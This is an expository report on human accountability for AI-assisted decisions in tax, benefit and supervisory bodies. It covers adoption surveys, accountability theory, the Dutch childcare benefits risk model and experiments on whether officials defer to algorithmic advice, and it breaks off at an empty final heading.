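# Human accountability for AI-assisted decisions in public financial institutions

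## Public financial institutions, their decisions and what accountability means

Public financial institutions are public bodies that use powers given by law to set monetary policy, supervise finance, collect taxes, pay benefits, lend or invest. Most are central banks, financial supervisors, tax authorities or benefit agencies, but public development banks and sovereign wealth funds are also included. Each has a legal mandate, meaning the objectives, functions and powers that legislation gives it and the limits on them.

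Staff in these institutions now use artificial intelligence (AI), both statistical models that learn from past cases to score new ones and generative models that read and write text. A tax inspector may review returns in the order a risk model ranks them. A bank supervisor may start from a machine-written summary of a bank's board minutes. Both are examples of decision support, in which a person or board keeps the formal power to decide and must answer for the result, even when software did much of the work behind it.

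### Three kinds of decision

A tax assessment, a banking licence or a fine concerns one person or firm. That person or firm receives a letter, can normally expect a statement of reasons (an account of the facts and law behind the decision) and can challenge the decision in court.

No tax authority can audit every return, so officials use risk selection, in which a rule or model estimates where problems are most likely. Errors in the ranking produce few complaints because people who are selected rarely learn why, and people who are passed over never learn that they were considered. Auditors are more likely than taxpayers to find these errors, if anyone does.

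General policy, such as an interest rate, applies to everyone, so a household cannot appeal against a rate rise on the grounds that the central bank misjudged the effect on that household's mortgage. Central bankers defend such decisions in published minutes and before parliamentary committees.

These kinds of decision can overlap. *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025), a survey for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, describes a tool that one authority built for supervising payment firms. The firms' external auditors write long compliance reports every year, in formats that range from scanned pages to slides. One module extracts the text, then a language model summarises it by topic and grades the firm's compliance. Supervisors use the same results to choose firms for examination and to identify firms that should face enforcement.

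### How far AI has spread

Published figures for AI use among financial authorities range from 2% to about three-quarters, largely because the researchers asked different questions. Prenio asked about generative AI in supervision. *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (Central Banking, 2026) counted any use of AI for supervision. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) grouped authorities by how mature their use was. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues (S&P Global, 2026) reported results from a separate survey by the Cambridge SupTech Lab and Digital Transformation Solutions.

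| Source | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prenio | 42 authorities, early 2025 | Generative AI in supervision | 32 experimenting, developing or using, of which 12 already using |
| Central Banking | 35 institutions, 2026 | Any AI in supervision | 74.3% using, against 24.2% in the 2025 round |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | 130 central banks and regulators, 2026 | Maturity of AI use | 8% little or none, 40% exploring, 33% piloting, 18% scaling up, 2% transforming their work |
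| Fernández and colleagues | 148 supervisors, 2025 | Generative AI | 36% not applicable, 30% exploring, 16% piloting, 16% limited deployment, 2% sustained deployment |

The high figure in the second row includes authorities whose staff use AI for little more than summarising documents. Summarising and document preparation were the most common uses in Central Banking's *Supervision Benchmarks 2026* (2026), while 45.7% of respondents used AI to analyse data. With 35 respondents, each institution accounts for almost three percentage points, so a change in who replied could explain some of the jump since 2025. On the policy side, central bank economists rated AI's impact on their work at three out of five in Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026), nearly 50% higher than in 2023 and 2024.

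The gap in AI use between financial authorities in richer and poorer countries is harder to measure than the usual figures suggest. CGAP, a financial-inclusion partnership based at the World Bank, reports in *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion* that 85% of authorities in advanced economies use "AI-powered" supervisory technology, against 53% in emerging and developing ones. But the underlying survey covered supervisory technology with or without AI. Figures from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance are a better guide to AI itself: 33% of 51 regulators in advanced economies had reached the scaling or transforming stage, against 10% of 79 elsewhere. Prenio found no marked difference between the two groups, but the respondents in that study belonged to a network for authorities interested in supervisory technology, which probably left out many of those furthest behind.

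None of these surveys set out to count tax authorities or benefit agencies. Supervisors, at least, remained formally in charge. Most authorities using generative tools let supervisors decide whether to use them, and Prenio found only one with a tool that staff needed to complete a process.

### An actor and a forum

People use "accountability" for almost any good quality in government. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is an official or organisation with "the obligation to explain and justify conduct". The forum is the person or body entitled to ask questions and judge the answers, such as a court or a parliament. The actor must also face possible consequences, which may be as formal as a fine or as informal as the discomfort of appearing in front of television cameras. The forum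 need not impose these consequences itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

Software cannot be the actor in this scheme because it has no conduct to justify and nothing to lose. Publication does not amount to accountability either. A tax authority that puts a description of its risk model online is transparent, and a journalist may make good use of the description, but no forum has yet questioned the authority about it. Bovens also separates accountability from control. A minister who orders staff to switch off a model exercises control, but the order does not require anyone to explain their conduct.

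Different forums apply different tests, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A judge decides whether one assessment was lawful, while an auditor may care more about whether the selection model sends inspectors to the right places overall. A model can do well on the auditor's test and still be wrong about the taxpayer in court.

Institutions also account for their decisions after making them, sometimes years later. By then the analyst may have left and engineers may have retrained the model, so that the same file would get a different score. To answer for a decision, an institution needs a decision record, which is stored evidence of what the system produced, who reviewed it, what they changed and who took responsibility.

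The formal power to decide, the duty to explain, personal liability and actual control over the outcome can each fall to a different person or body, though people often treat them as one thing. The formal power to decide belongs to the person or body named in the statute, such as an inspector or a board. The duty to explain may fall on a lawyer who defends the assessment in court, or on a governor who appears before parliament. Personal liability means that an individual pays, loses a post or faces prosecution. It may never arise from an ordinary wrong assessment, because the institution corrects the error. Actual control over the outcome is a matter of fact, and may lie with the data scientist who chose a cut-off score or the manager who set a target of forty files a day, even though neither is named in the decision letter.

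### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

When control is spread out like this, a forum may struggle to find anyone to hold responsible. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Dennis Thompson, 1980) calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision, in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible.

A forum can hold the organisation's leader accountable. This is quick, but a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" often suffers little, and the search for others who were responsible tends to stop there. The forum can also treat the whole organisation as the actor, which Bovens says courts often do because it spares them from working out who did what. Thompson objects that relying on this approach alone either blames every member equally or excuses them all. A third option is to judge each official by their own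 contribution, which is fairer but takes far more work.

Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argued that tracing failures to responsible individuals is laborious but more feasible than it looks. On the usual criteria, people are responsible for an outcome to the extent that their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. Ignorance is a weaker excuse than it seems, because some faults are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them, even without knowing which subordinate will make which mistake. Uncritical acceptance of software output is surely one of these faults by now. A manager who gives inspectors a scoring tool can predict that at least one of them will accept a bad flag without checking it.

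Thompson proposed addressing harm that still cannot be fully attributed to individuals' actions by naming people in advance to oversee the design of the process, and to change it or recommend changes when it fails. He conceded the irony that this adds more people to the process, though with clearer duties. The proposal also depends on the overseers being able to get a model altered or stopped, because without that power they are mainly there to take the blame.

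*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines how people come to be blamed for failures in automated systems that they barely controlled. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they wrongly believed that too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and the readings they used instead were misleading. Managers had also tolerated a recurring blockage for weeks. Newspapers still blamed human error, and the presidential commission emphasized human failures in its report, though it also described systemic ones.

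Elish claims that the operators took blame out of proportion to their control, not that they were faultless. Her cases show that this can happen, but not how often. They are also accidents that unfolded quickly, whereas a tax inspector can usually put a file aside and look again the next day. This extra time makes it more reasonable to hold the inspector accountable, provided the workload allows a second look. It also makes the opposite problem possible, where an official who had the time and the papers to check a case evades responsibility by blaming the computer.

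### Review, reasons and audit

Institutions often respond to concerns about accountability by promising a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before an automated output takes effect. A clerk who clicks "approve" three hundred times a day without assessing the cases meets this definition. Meaningful human intervention, a stricter standard that courts have begun to test, requires a reviewer who has the authority, knowledge, information and time to change the outcome, and who actually assesses the case.

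Automation bias, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than it deserves, including by failing to notice its errors, is one reason the difference matters. Overreliance is a particular instance of accepting an output that the available evidence should have led someone to question. How strongly this bias affects officials is a question for experiments. CGAP adds that if the data leave out part of the market, supervisors who follow the output may look in the wrong places, and that this risk may be greater where skilled staff are scarce.

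An explanation of a model is also easily confused with the reasons for a decision. The explanation describes how the software arrived at its output, for example that late filings and a fast-growing loan book pushed a firm's score up. The reasons given to the firm should cover which facts the authority established, which rule it applied and why those facts led it to apply that rule. An authority could explain the score perfectly and still lack a lawful ground for restricting a licence. It could also have excellent grounds from an on-site inspection prompted by an opaque model, but nobody could then explain why the inspector went to that firm and not to its competitor. World Bank staff, in a summary for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, write that supervisors must keep final authority over AI-assisted decisions and be able to explain their rationale.

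An audit is an examination against a stated standard by someone independent of those who built or used the system. Auditors can test the model, including its error rates and its treatment of different groups, or the procedure around it. A good result on one does not imply a good result on the other. Reviewers override a model when they make a decision that departs from its output. If they never do, the model may be excellent, or they may have stopped reading. An auditor can tell which only if there is evidence of what the reviewers looked at.

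### A flag, a memo and a signature

Suppose a supervisor uses a tool like the one for payment firms. The software misreads a scanned table and flags a firm for failing to protect customers' money. An analyst with eleven other firms to cover that week finds the software's summary plausible and drafts a memo recommending a restriction on the firm's licence. A committee approves the restriction as one of nine items on its agenda. The firm goes to court and produces the original table.

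The committee members held the formal power and could have changed the outcome by refusing or by asking for the auditor's report. But they knew only what the memo told them, and unless the analyst had marked the passage, they could not know that the central finding came from software. The court will want facts and a legal ground from the authority, and "the system graded the firm as non-compliant" is neither. The members can also be asked why they were willing to restrict a licence without seeing the source document.

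The analyst was best placed to know the facts about this firm, because the report was in the file. It is fair to ask which pages the analyst read and why the flag seemed right. But if the report was two hundred pages long and the manager had allowed twenty minutes for it, the manager should answer much of that question. The analyst also could not have known that the tool often misreads scanned tables unless someone had said so.

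The people who built and approved the tool had probably never heard of the firm, but they could know the tool's error rate on scanned tables if they had measured it. They could have made the tool show the source page beside each grade, or kept scans out of it. They should have to justify their testing, the warnings they passed on and the decision to put the tool into use.

The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish two forms of the problem of many hands: a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for the outcome, and fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. The licence case is fragmented because different people are responsible for the poor testing, the unchecked memo and the unsupported restriction. It could still look like a void to a judge if the developers kept no test results and the minutes record only "approved".

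Now suppose the software makes the opposite mistake and grades a firm as compliant when its customers' money is missing. No analyst opens the file, no committee meets and nobody writes a memo, so no human reviews the choice to leave the firm alone. That choice may do more damage than the wrongful restriction did. The people who can answer for it are those who set the threshold for flagging a firm and those who decided whether anyone would check a sample of the firms below it.

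## The Dutch childcare benefits model and human review without reasons

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to choose which childcare benefit applications officials should check by hand. Officials made every decision that followed, but nobody told them why the model had picked a file. In the same years, the authority wrongly labelled thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments that many could not afford. The Dutch call this the *toeslagenaffaire*, or childcare benefits affair. Sources disagree about how large a part the model played in it.

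### Pay first, check later

Childcare benefit refunds part of what working or studying parents spend on registered childcare. The share ran from 33.3% for high earners to 96% for low-income households, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a human rights study of the model. The tax authority paid in advance and calculated the final amount later, so a parent whose details were wrong could end up in debt. Parents on low incomes received the most, so they had the most to pay back.

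By 2013 politicians were pressing the benefits division, then part of the tax authority, to find fraud. A criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. The division built the model that year for childcare and rent benefits, with the stated aim of catching mistakes before they grew into large debts.

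### From application to score

The fullest official description of the model is a letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). The developers began with a list of possible indicators, including income, existing benefit debts, the number of children, whether the parent had a partner, the type of childcare and the distance between home and nursery. They then fed the model thousands of applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect.

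For each indicator, the software calculated the value that best separated the two groups. For example, errors might be more common when the nursery was over ten kilometres from home. An indicator carried more points when the difference between the groups was clearer. A small parental contribution to the childcare bill often added many points. Other values lowered the score because they were typical of correct applications.

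Every month, just before payment, the model gave each draft award a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. The tax authority paid most applications automatically and sent the highest scores to officials.

The cut-off is less clear. In *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, recorded that officials received the 100 highest scores, but also that they had a rule to check everything above 0.8 and then the next highest. The ministry, however, wrote that the number checked depended on how many staff were available. The benefits agency later counted about 26,000 selected childcare applications, or roughly 325 a month, so staffing probably mattered more than any fixed cut-off. An application with the same score could be delayed for a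 long time in one month and paid immediately in another.

Parents with a new application received nothing until the review ended, sometimes months later. Parents who already had an award kept receiving the old amount during the review, without any increase they had requested. Amnesty International writes that selection suspended benefit payments, but according to the official account, this happened only with new applications.

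### What the reviewer could see

The reviewing official checked the file against the legal conditions, asked the parent for documents if something looked wrong or incomplete, and then approved, reduced or stopped the benefit. The official did not see the score or the indicators behind it.

Hiding a score has some merit, since officials cannot defer to a number they have not seen. But they presumably knew that an unusual file had been sent to them for a reason, so hiding the indicators left them suspicious without knowing the grounds for suspicion.

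Suppose the model flags a mother because her nursery is 14 kilometres from home, but the nursery is next door to her office. An official who knew that the distance had triggered the flag could ask one question and close the file. The official could also tell the developers that distance from home is a poor warning sign for parents who commute. An official who doesn't know the reason for the flag has to check everything and may ask for every document. The Dutch reviewers were given no reasons, so they could correct a decision about one parent but could not identify what the model had got wrong.

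The developers learned from each review whether the official had found the application correct or incorrect, and they used these results as new training examples. But "incorrect" covered much more than false claims. The Ministerie van Financiën admitted that officials had wrongly cut benefits when parents did not send documents, or when staff failed to record documents that parents had sent.

A later study by the benefits agency shows how often this could have happened. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (Dienst Toeslagen, 2024) examined 600 childcare files that the model had selected. Officials wrote to 448 of the applicants for information, and 221 did not reply or replied incompletely. The law required a reminder before officials could stop the benefit, but only 71 of the 221 got one. In some work processes, staff stopped the benefit at the same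 time as they sent the reminder. Of the 67 applicants in the sample who objected or asked for a revision, 46 succeeded.

When a parent's failure to reply is recorded as an error, a model trained on those records will give higher scores to people who resemble parents who do not answer official letters. More of these people then face a review, some of them do not reply either, and the next version of the model trains on their cases too. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the applications that the model selected. That figure included cuts that officials should never have made, though a manager could easily read it as proof that the model worked.

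Reviewing randomly chosen files is the usual remedy, because it shows how often the model misses errors and how often people with low scores would also fail the check. Officials reviewed some random applications over the years, but the ministry did not say how many. Feedback from reviews could also sometimes correct the model. Non-Dutch applicants initially scored as riskier, but this effect shrank as reviewers found more of their applications correct, and the developers dropped the nationality indicator from the childcare model in October 2018. This took more than five years, during which staff evaluated the model's technical performance and yield. The ministry conceded that they had not thought enough about the model's purpose or its output as a whole.

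### The blacklist and the "1x1" box

The tax authority also kept a database of risk signals about people, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), which became known as its fraud blacklist. The authority switched it off in February 2020 because it broke data protection rules. Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe's *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* studied the authority's processes with methods engineers use to trace accidents in complex systems. Several divisions could add or change signals, each by its own standards, so a caseworker could not tell who had entered a signal or acted on it.

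They also describe a feedback loop around a monitoring list of people suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Once someone was on the list, risk models flagged any new signal about them and sent it to a caseworker. More checks meant more chances to find wrongdoing, or to see it where there was none. Until 2019, developers also trained and tested the risk models on data from the list, so an unconfirmed suspicion could help generate new ones. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average.

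Enbergs and colleagues do not name the risk classification model among those trained on the list. There is better evidence that information flowed from the model to fraud investigators. In a second letter, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022), the government acknowledged that staff had added the model's scores to the files of a team that screened reports of abuse. That team could pass the information to fraud investigators and to the supervision teams that reviewed applications. Reviewers who could not ordinarily see a score could therefore receive it with an allegation of fraud.

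The "1x1" marking was much simpler technology. It was a box that staff ticked by default, before any manual assessment, for people who had unknowingly submitted a faulty tax return. The tick meant that the case needed a further look. But caseworkers at the national debt collection centre had been misinformed and thought it meant that colleagues had already verified fraud, so they denied these people a personal payment plan, as Enbergs and colleagues explain. This differs from ordinary automation bias because the caseworkers were following the meaning they had been given. A short written reason beside the tick might have prevented the mistake.

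### Who the model selected

The ministry found that parents with a family income below €20,000, without a partner or without Dutch nationality were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest childcare scores, compared with applicants in general. So were city residents, parents of several children in childcare and heavy users of childcare. A wider analysis covered about 79,000 people whose applications for rent or childcare benefits were reviewed by officials between 2014 and 2019. It again found that the model had disproportionately selected single people, people on low incomes and non-Dutch people.

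The model may well have selected low earners more often partly because they receive the largest benefits, so their mistakes can lead to the large debts it was built to prevent. The result was still harmful because these families were also the least able to wait for a payment. The Ministerie van Financiën accepted that it could not rule out bias.

The model used nationality directly, through a yes-or-no indicator for Dutch citizenship. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. Being non-Dutch raised the score but could not trigger a review on its own. Staff had included the indicator because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in their experience, non-Dutch applicants made more mistakes on the forms.

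A foreign parent's right to the benefit depended on lawful residence, so the authority had a legitimate reason to hold some of this information. But the model treated being foreign as a warning sign in itself, without checking whether the applicant lived in the country lawfully. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unnecessary, unlawful and discriminatory.

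Dropping the indicator did not remove every link to nationality, because the model also used the age of a person's citizen service number. The developers had included this second indicator to measure how long someone had been in the Netherlands. The Ministerie van Financiën did not acknowledge its link to nationality until 2022.

### How much of the harm came from the model

The model selected people for review, but how much they had to repay for a mistake depended largely on the law as officials applied it until the end of 2019. Suppose a single mother has childcare costs of €12,000 and is entitled to 96% of them, or €11,520. She should pay the remaining €480 but pays only €400. If the authority based her benefit on the €11,920 actually paid, she would owe about €77. Under the "all or nothing" approach, she could have to repay the full €11,520 because of the unpaid €80.

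Debt recovery made this worse. Amnesty International reports that the authority automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" against parents whom it had labelled as fraudsters if they had to repay more than €3,000. These parents then lost the right to pay in instalments. Officials could therefore turn a small shortfall into a large debt and then treat the size of the debt as evidence of bad faith.

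Judging by figures from Dienst Toeslagen, these rules seem to have mattered a great deal. Of the 26,054 childcare applications that the model selected, 3,085 (12%) ended with the intent-or-negligence label, compared with 612 of 66,828 (less than 1%) for rent benefit. Staff used the same kind of model for both benefits, so the model is unlikely to explain most of this thirteenfold difference. The agency suggests that childcare debts more often crossed the threshold for an automatic label.

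Managers also had a reason to put recovering money ahead of accuracy, because they had to show that their fraud detection brought in enough to cover its costs. Amnesty International calls this a perverse incentive. Some of the worst investigations did not start with the model. For instance, after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

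Dienst Toeslagen tried to isolate the model's effect by comparing its childcare files with 600 others that officials had reviewed because the benefit was high.

| What happened | Selected by the model | Selected for a high benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Phone contact with the parent or a third party | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
| Several reviews for the same benefit year | 53 of 600 | 67 of 600 |
| Official flagged the person for future manual checks | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
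| Benefits staff entered the person in the FSV within a year | 17 of 600 | 24 of 600 |
| Later recognised as a victim of the affair | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

The agency concluded that there was no sign of harsher treatment after the model selected an application. The flag for future checks was a partial exception, because it sent every later application from a flagged person to an official, though few of these checks led to new requests for documents.

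This is reasonable evidence that harsh review was not limited to files the model selected, but weak evidence that the model did little harm. The researchers sampled equal numbers of reduced, stopped, unchanged and increased benefits, so they could not test whether people the model selected lost money more often. They did not judge whether any individual decision was right. The comparison files also came from the same years of strict enforcement, so the finding of "no harsher" treatment may only mean that both groups were treated equally harshly. Agency staff coded the files, although two outside professors checked the design and the results.

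Another way to estimate the model's share is to count victims. Of the more than 80,000 people selected for either benefit, the authorities had recognised about 5,500 as victims by January 2024. That is one in eight of the 44,000 parents who have received compensation. The figure is rough because some of the 5,500 may have been harmed by other checks, and the total of 44,000 is disputed.

Amnesty International describes the model as a small but important part of the affair. It mainly objects to who had to go through the review. That objection still holds given the agency's findings, because a model that sends poorer and non-Dutch families into a harsh process harms them even if the process is equally harsh for everyone else who goes through it.

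### Who had to answer for it

Several forums asked about the model while it was in use but did not get reliable answers. In 2013 the deputy national ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator. In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select childcare applicants for extra checks. The director of the benefits division admitted in April 2019 that the tax authority's statements had been wrong or incomplete. In December 2021 the government also told parliament that certain fraud investigations had not used the model, then corrected this four months later.

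Poor records made the questions harder to answer. The authority had not documented how it trained the model before March 2016. An employee had also deleted database searches by nationality, citing data protection rules, so investigators could not establish what staff had done with most of the results.

A parliamentary committee called the treatment of parents an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The political consequences were limited, because elections were due in March anyway and Mark Rutte, the prime minister, went on to lead the next cabinet. The data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in December 2021 for unlawfully processing nationality data, and €3.7 million in April 2022 for the FSV. Both fines came out of public money because the minister was legally responsible for the data.

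Attempts to have the tax authority prosecuted failed when public prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation, according to a report in the newspaper *Trouw* that Amnesty International cites. The cabinet and the ministry answered for the affair as institutions, but it is much harder to find anyone who answered for specific choices, such as withholding the reasons from reviewers or training the model on their mistakes.

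### Redress and its own errors

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud. It had expected a few thousand victims, but more than 68,000 people came forward. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 compensated parents had not been victims (summarised in NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). NRC relied on seven people close to the process and on internal emails and memos. If NRC's figure is right, at least €600 million went to parents who were not victims.

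The dispute is about whether the tax authority sent parents a letter before stopping their benefits. The government treated parents as victims if it had not, because they had then had no chance to respond. Officials warned from the start that records showed the tax authority had sent letters to many of these parents. According to NRC's sources, successive state secretaries blocked the use of those records, partly because they feared appearing to mistreat parents again. Government auditors confirmed in 2026 that the records existed and found no reason to doubt their accuracy.

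The ministry replied that it could not say how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file. It had assumed that the records were incomplete and had chosen to believe the parents. The records may not settle every case either, because some letters stopped the benefit and asked for documents at the same time. A parent whose file records such a letter still had no fair chance to answer before losing the money. Hart van Nederland reported in *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) that the ministry will not reclaim the compensation. The wrong payments also delayed help for real victims.

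Officials have finished nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases, according to *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (1848.nl, 2026), the government's progress report on the first half of 2026. Compensation for further damage is slower. Parents can use a ministry website, where they may get an offer within a month, or tell their story to a foundation called SGH, which takes about three times as long. Four in five choose SGH, according to *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (Dagblad010, 2026). SGH completes about 300 cases a month and would need to complete at least 675 for the government to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027.

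Some families also lost custody of their children. The government had promised to reassess these cases but will not do so for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). The children of one affected parent sued the state, and in a judgment published on 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague held the state liable for the harm they had suffered. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) have since put parliamentary questions about the ruling to the state secretary in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

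## Experiments on whether officials defer to algorithmic advice

Records from the childcare benefits affair cannot show how officials would have decided without the model. Researchers can test how advice affects decisions by giving similar people the same kind of case and varying the advice. Participants in such experiments often ignored advice, including advice that would have earned them money. Their response depended on the task, the other evidence they had and what they already believed.

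### Dutch civil servants and the teachers

Besides showing automation bias, people may misuse advice through selective adherence, which means following it mainly when it fits what they already think of a person or group. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), which reports three experiments in the Netherlands.

In two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people judged teachers with the help of a prediction of each teacher's performance, which conflicted with other evidence. Some participants were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that human experts had. The algorithm group did not follow the prediction more often than the expert group in either experiment, so the results did not support the idea that people defer to machines in particular.

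The larger of these experiments also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They again found no automation bias, but this time no selective adherence either. They suggest that recent news coverage of the childcare benefits affair had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no sample of civil servants from before the affair. Officials may always have differed from the general public on this task, or they may have known which answer looked bad.

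The result on automation bias shows only that participants did not trust an algorithm more than an expert. Officials who accepted bad advice from both without checking would produce the same result. The participants also had the conflicting evidence in front of them, whereas a tax inspector with many other files waiting may have to look for it.

In *'Just Like I Thought'* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found a similar pattern among Dutch police officers using a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgment. This makes such officers hard to mislead, but it also means that a good model will rarely correct their mistakes.

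Advice can also change how much weight people give to risk. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2021) asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated government decisions, including decisions about government loans. Participants who saw a risk assessment became more cautious about lending, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. Public lenders often exist to serve borrowers whom private banks turn away, so their staff could receive more accurate predictions of default and still depart from their legal mandate.

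### Lenders and recruiters with a fair or a biased model

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran a large experiment with bankers and recruiters. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* and set out the method in a conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

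The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, a stand-in for job performance. To simulate repaying a loan, each also received 100 units of experimental money to invest, which became 300, and chose how much to return to the lender.

The team then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

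In another experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 participants had no AI, 474 had a fair model and 477 had a generic model. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants' choices affected their earnings. Bankers kept what one of their chosen borrowers repaid, and recruiters earned a sum for each correct answer by one of their hires.

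Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. But even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. They followed the fair and generic models equally often and earned no more than people who had no AI.

The advice still changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals without AI favoured women over men. Those advised by the fair model showed no gender gap, while those advised by the generic model discriminated against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair model did not remove bias by nationality. A discriminatory model can therefore do harm even when reviewers don't always follow it, by shifting thousands of choices slightly in the same direction. An institution that only checks whether staff sometimes disagree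 with the model would miss this.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair model to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred. Their regressions make this less certain, because personal preferences affected choices about as much without AI as with it. The data are better evidence that participants kept their biases when they had AI advice than that they used overrides to act on them.

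Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest why a reviewer might let a biased recommendation stand. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and did not say they were willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

None of this research took place in a public institution, and adding up numbers is very different from running a tax office. The researchers also had no separate set of applicants to test the models on, so the models may be less accurate for new applicants than they appeared. Leaving out gender and nationality does not guarantee fairness, because other data can stand in for them, as the age of a citizen service number did in the Dutch benefits model.

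### When the algorithm was better and when the inspectors were

Two field experiments with Senegal's tax administration produced opposite results about the value of officials' judgment. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) studied a property tax census in Dakar that covered more than 41,600 properties. They randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods into two groups. In one, officials used their own judgment to value each property. In the other, an algorithm calculated the values from satellite data and details that officials entered on a tablet, such as a building's visible features. They also calculated the values a different algorithm would have produced from remotely collected data alone, and compared all three methods with professional valuations of 2,289 properties.

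| Who or what set the value | Average gap from the professional valuation | Effective tax rate on the most expensive fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' judgment | Baseline | 1.7% |
| Algorithm with details entered by officials | 45% smaller | 5.2% |
| Algorithm with remote data only | 56% smaller | 6.6% |

The tax code implied a rate of 8.6% for the most expensive fifth of properties, so all three methods undertaxed their owners. Officials' judgment was by far the worst method and resulted in a higher effective rate for cheap properties than for expensive ones. Knebelmann and colleagues attribute this more to limited knowledge than to corruption, because officials also undervalued expensive properties in photographs, where they had nothing to gain. Officials also valued the same photographed property 31% lower when the description said the owner was retired.

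Officials here made the algorithm's valuations worse by entering wrong details about the properties, without overriding any of them. A person required to approve the final figure would not catch these errors without checking the property details.

Officials were less likely than the algorithms to overvalue the cheapest properties, especially if they had met the owner. If the government mainly wants to avoid overcharging these owners, the researchers recommend keeping officials' judgment for the bottom fifth of properties and using the remote-data algorithm for the rest. A weakness of the comparison is that the researchers used professional valuations both to build the algorithms and to judge them. To check their results, they tested the algorithms on properties they had not used to build them, and also rebuilt the algorithms with values from their own surveys. The algorithms still outperformed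 officials in both checks.

*Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which tax inspectors selected half of Senegal's annual audit programme and a transparent risk score selected the other half. Audits chosen by the score uncovered 47% less evasion than those chosen by inspectors and were 17 percentage points less likely to take place. Inspectors may have avoided cases they had not picked, or they may have seen that some were not worth pursuing. Even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

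Differences in the data probably explain much of the contrast. The property algorithms were trained on thousands of professional valuations, but nobody had a comparable list of how much tax each firm had evaded. Inspectors could also use local knowledge that was missing from the files. A model's success at one task therefore does not show that staff should defer to a model at another, even within the same tax office.

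People who receive advice may also prefer to have a human involved. Yang, Bauer, Li and Hinz (2026) tested this with customers of a large European savings bank in *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me*. Some received investment advice from AI alone, while for others a banker had the final say on the advice. The banker's involvement did not lower the quality of the advice, and customers were more likely to follow it, particularly for riskier investments. This is encouraging for human review, but it also means that a human name on a letter can increase trust in the advice even when the human has added nothing.

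### Advice from language models

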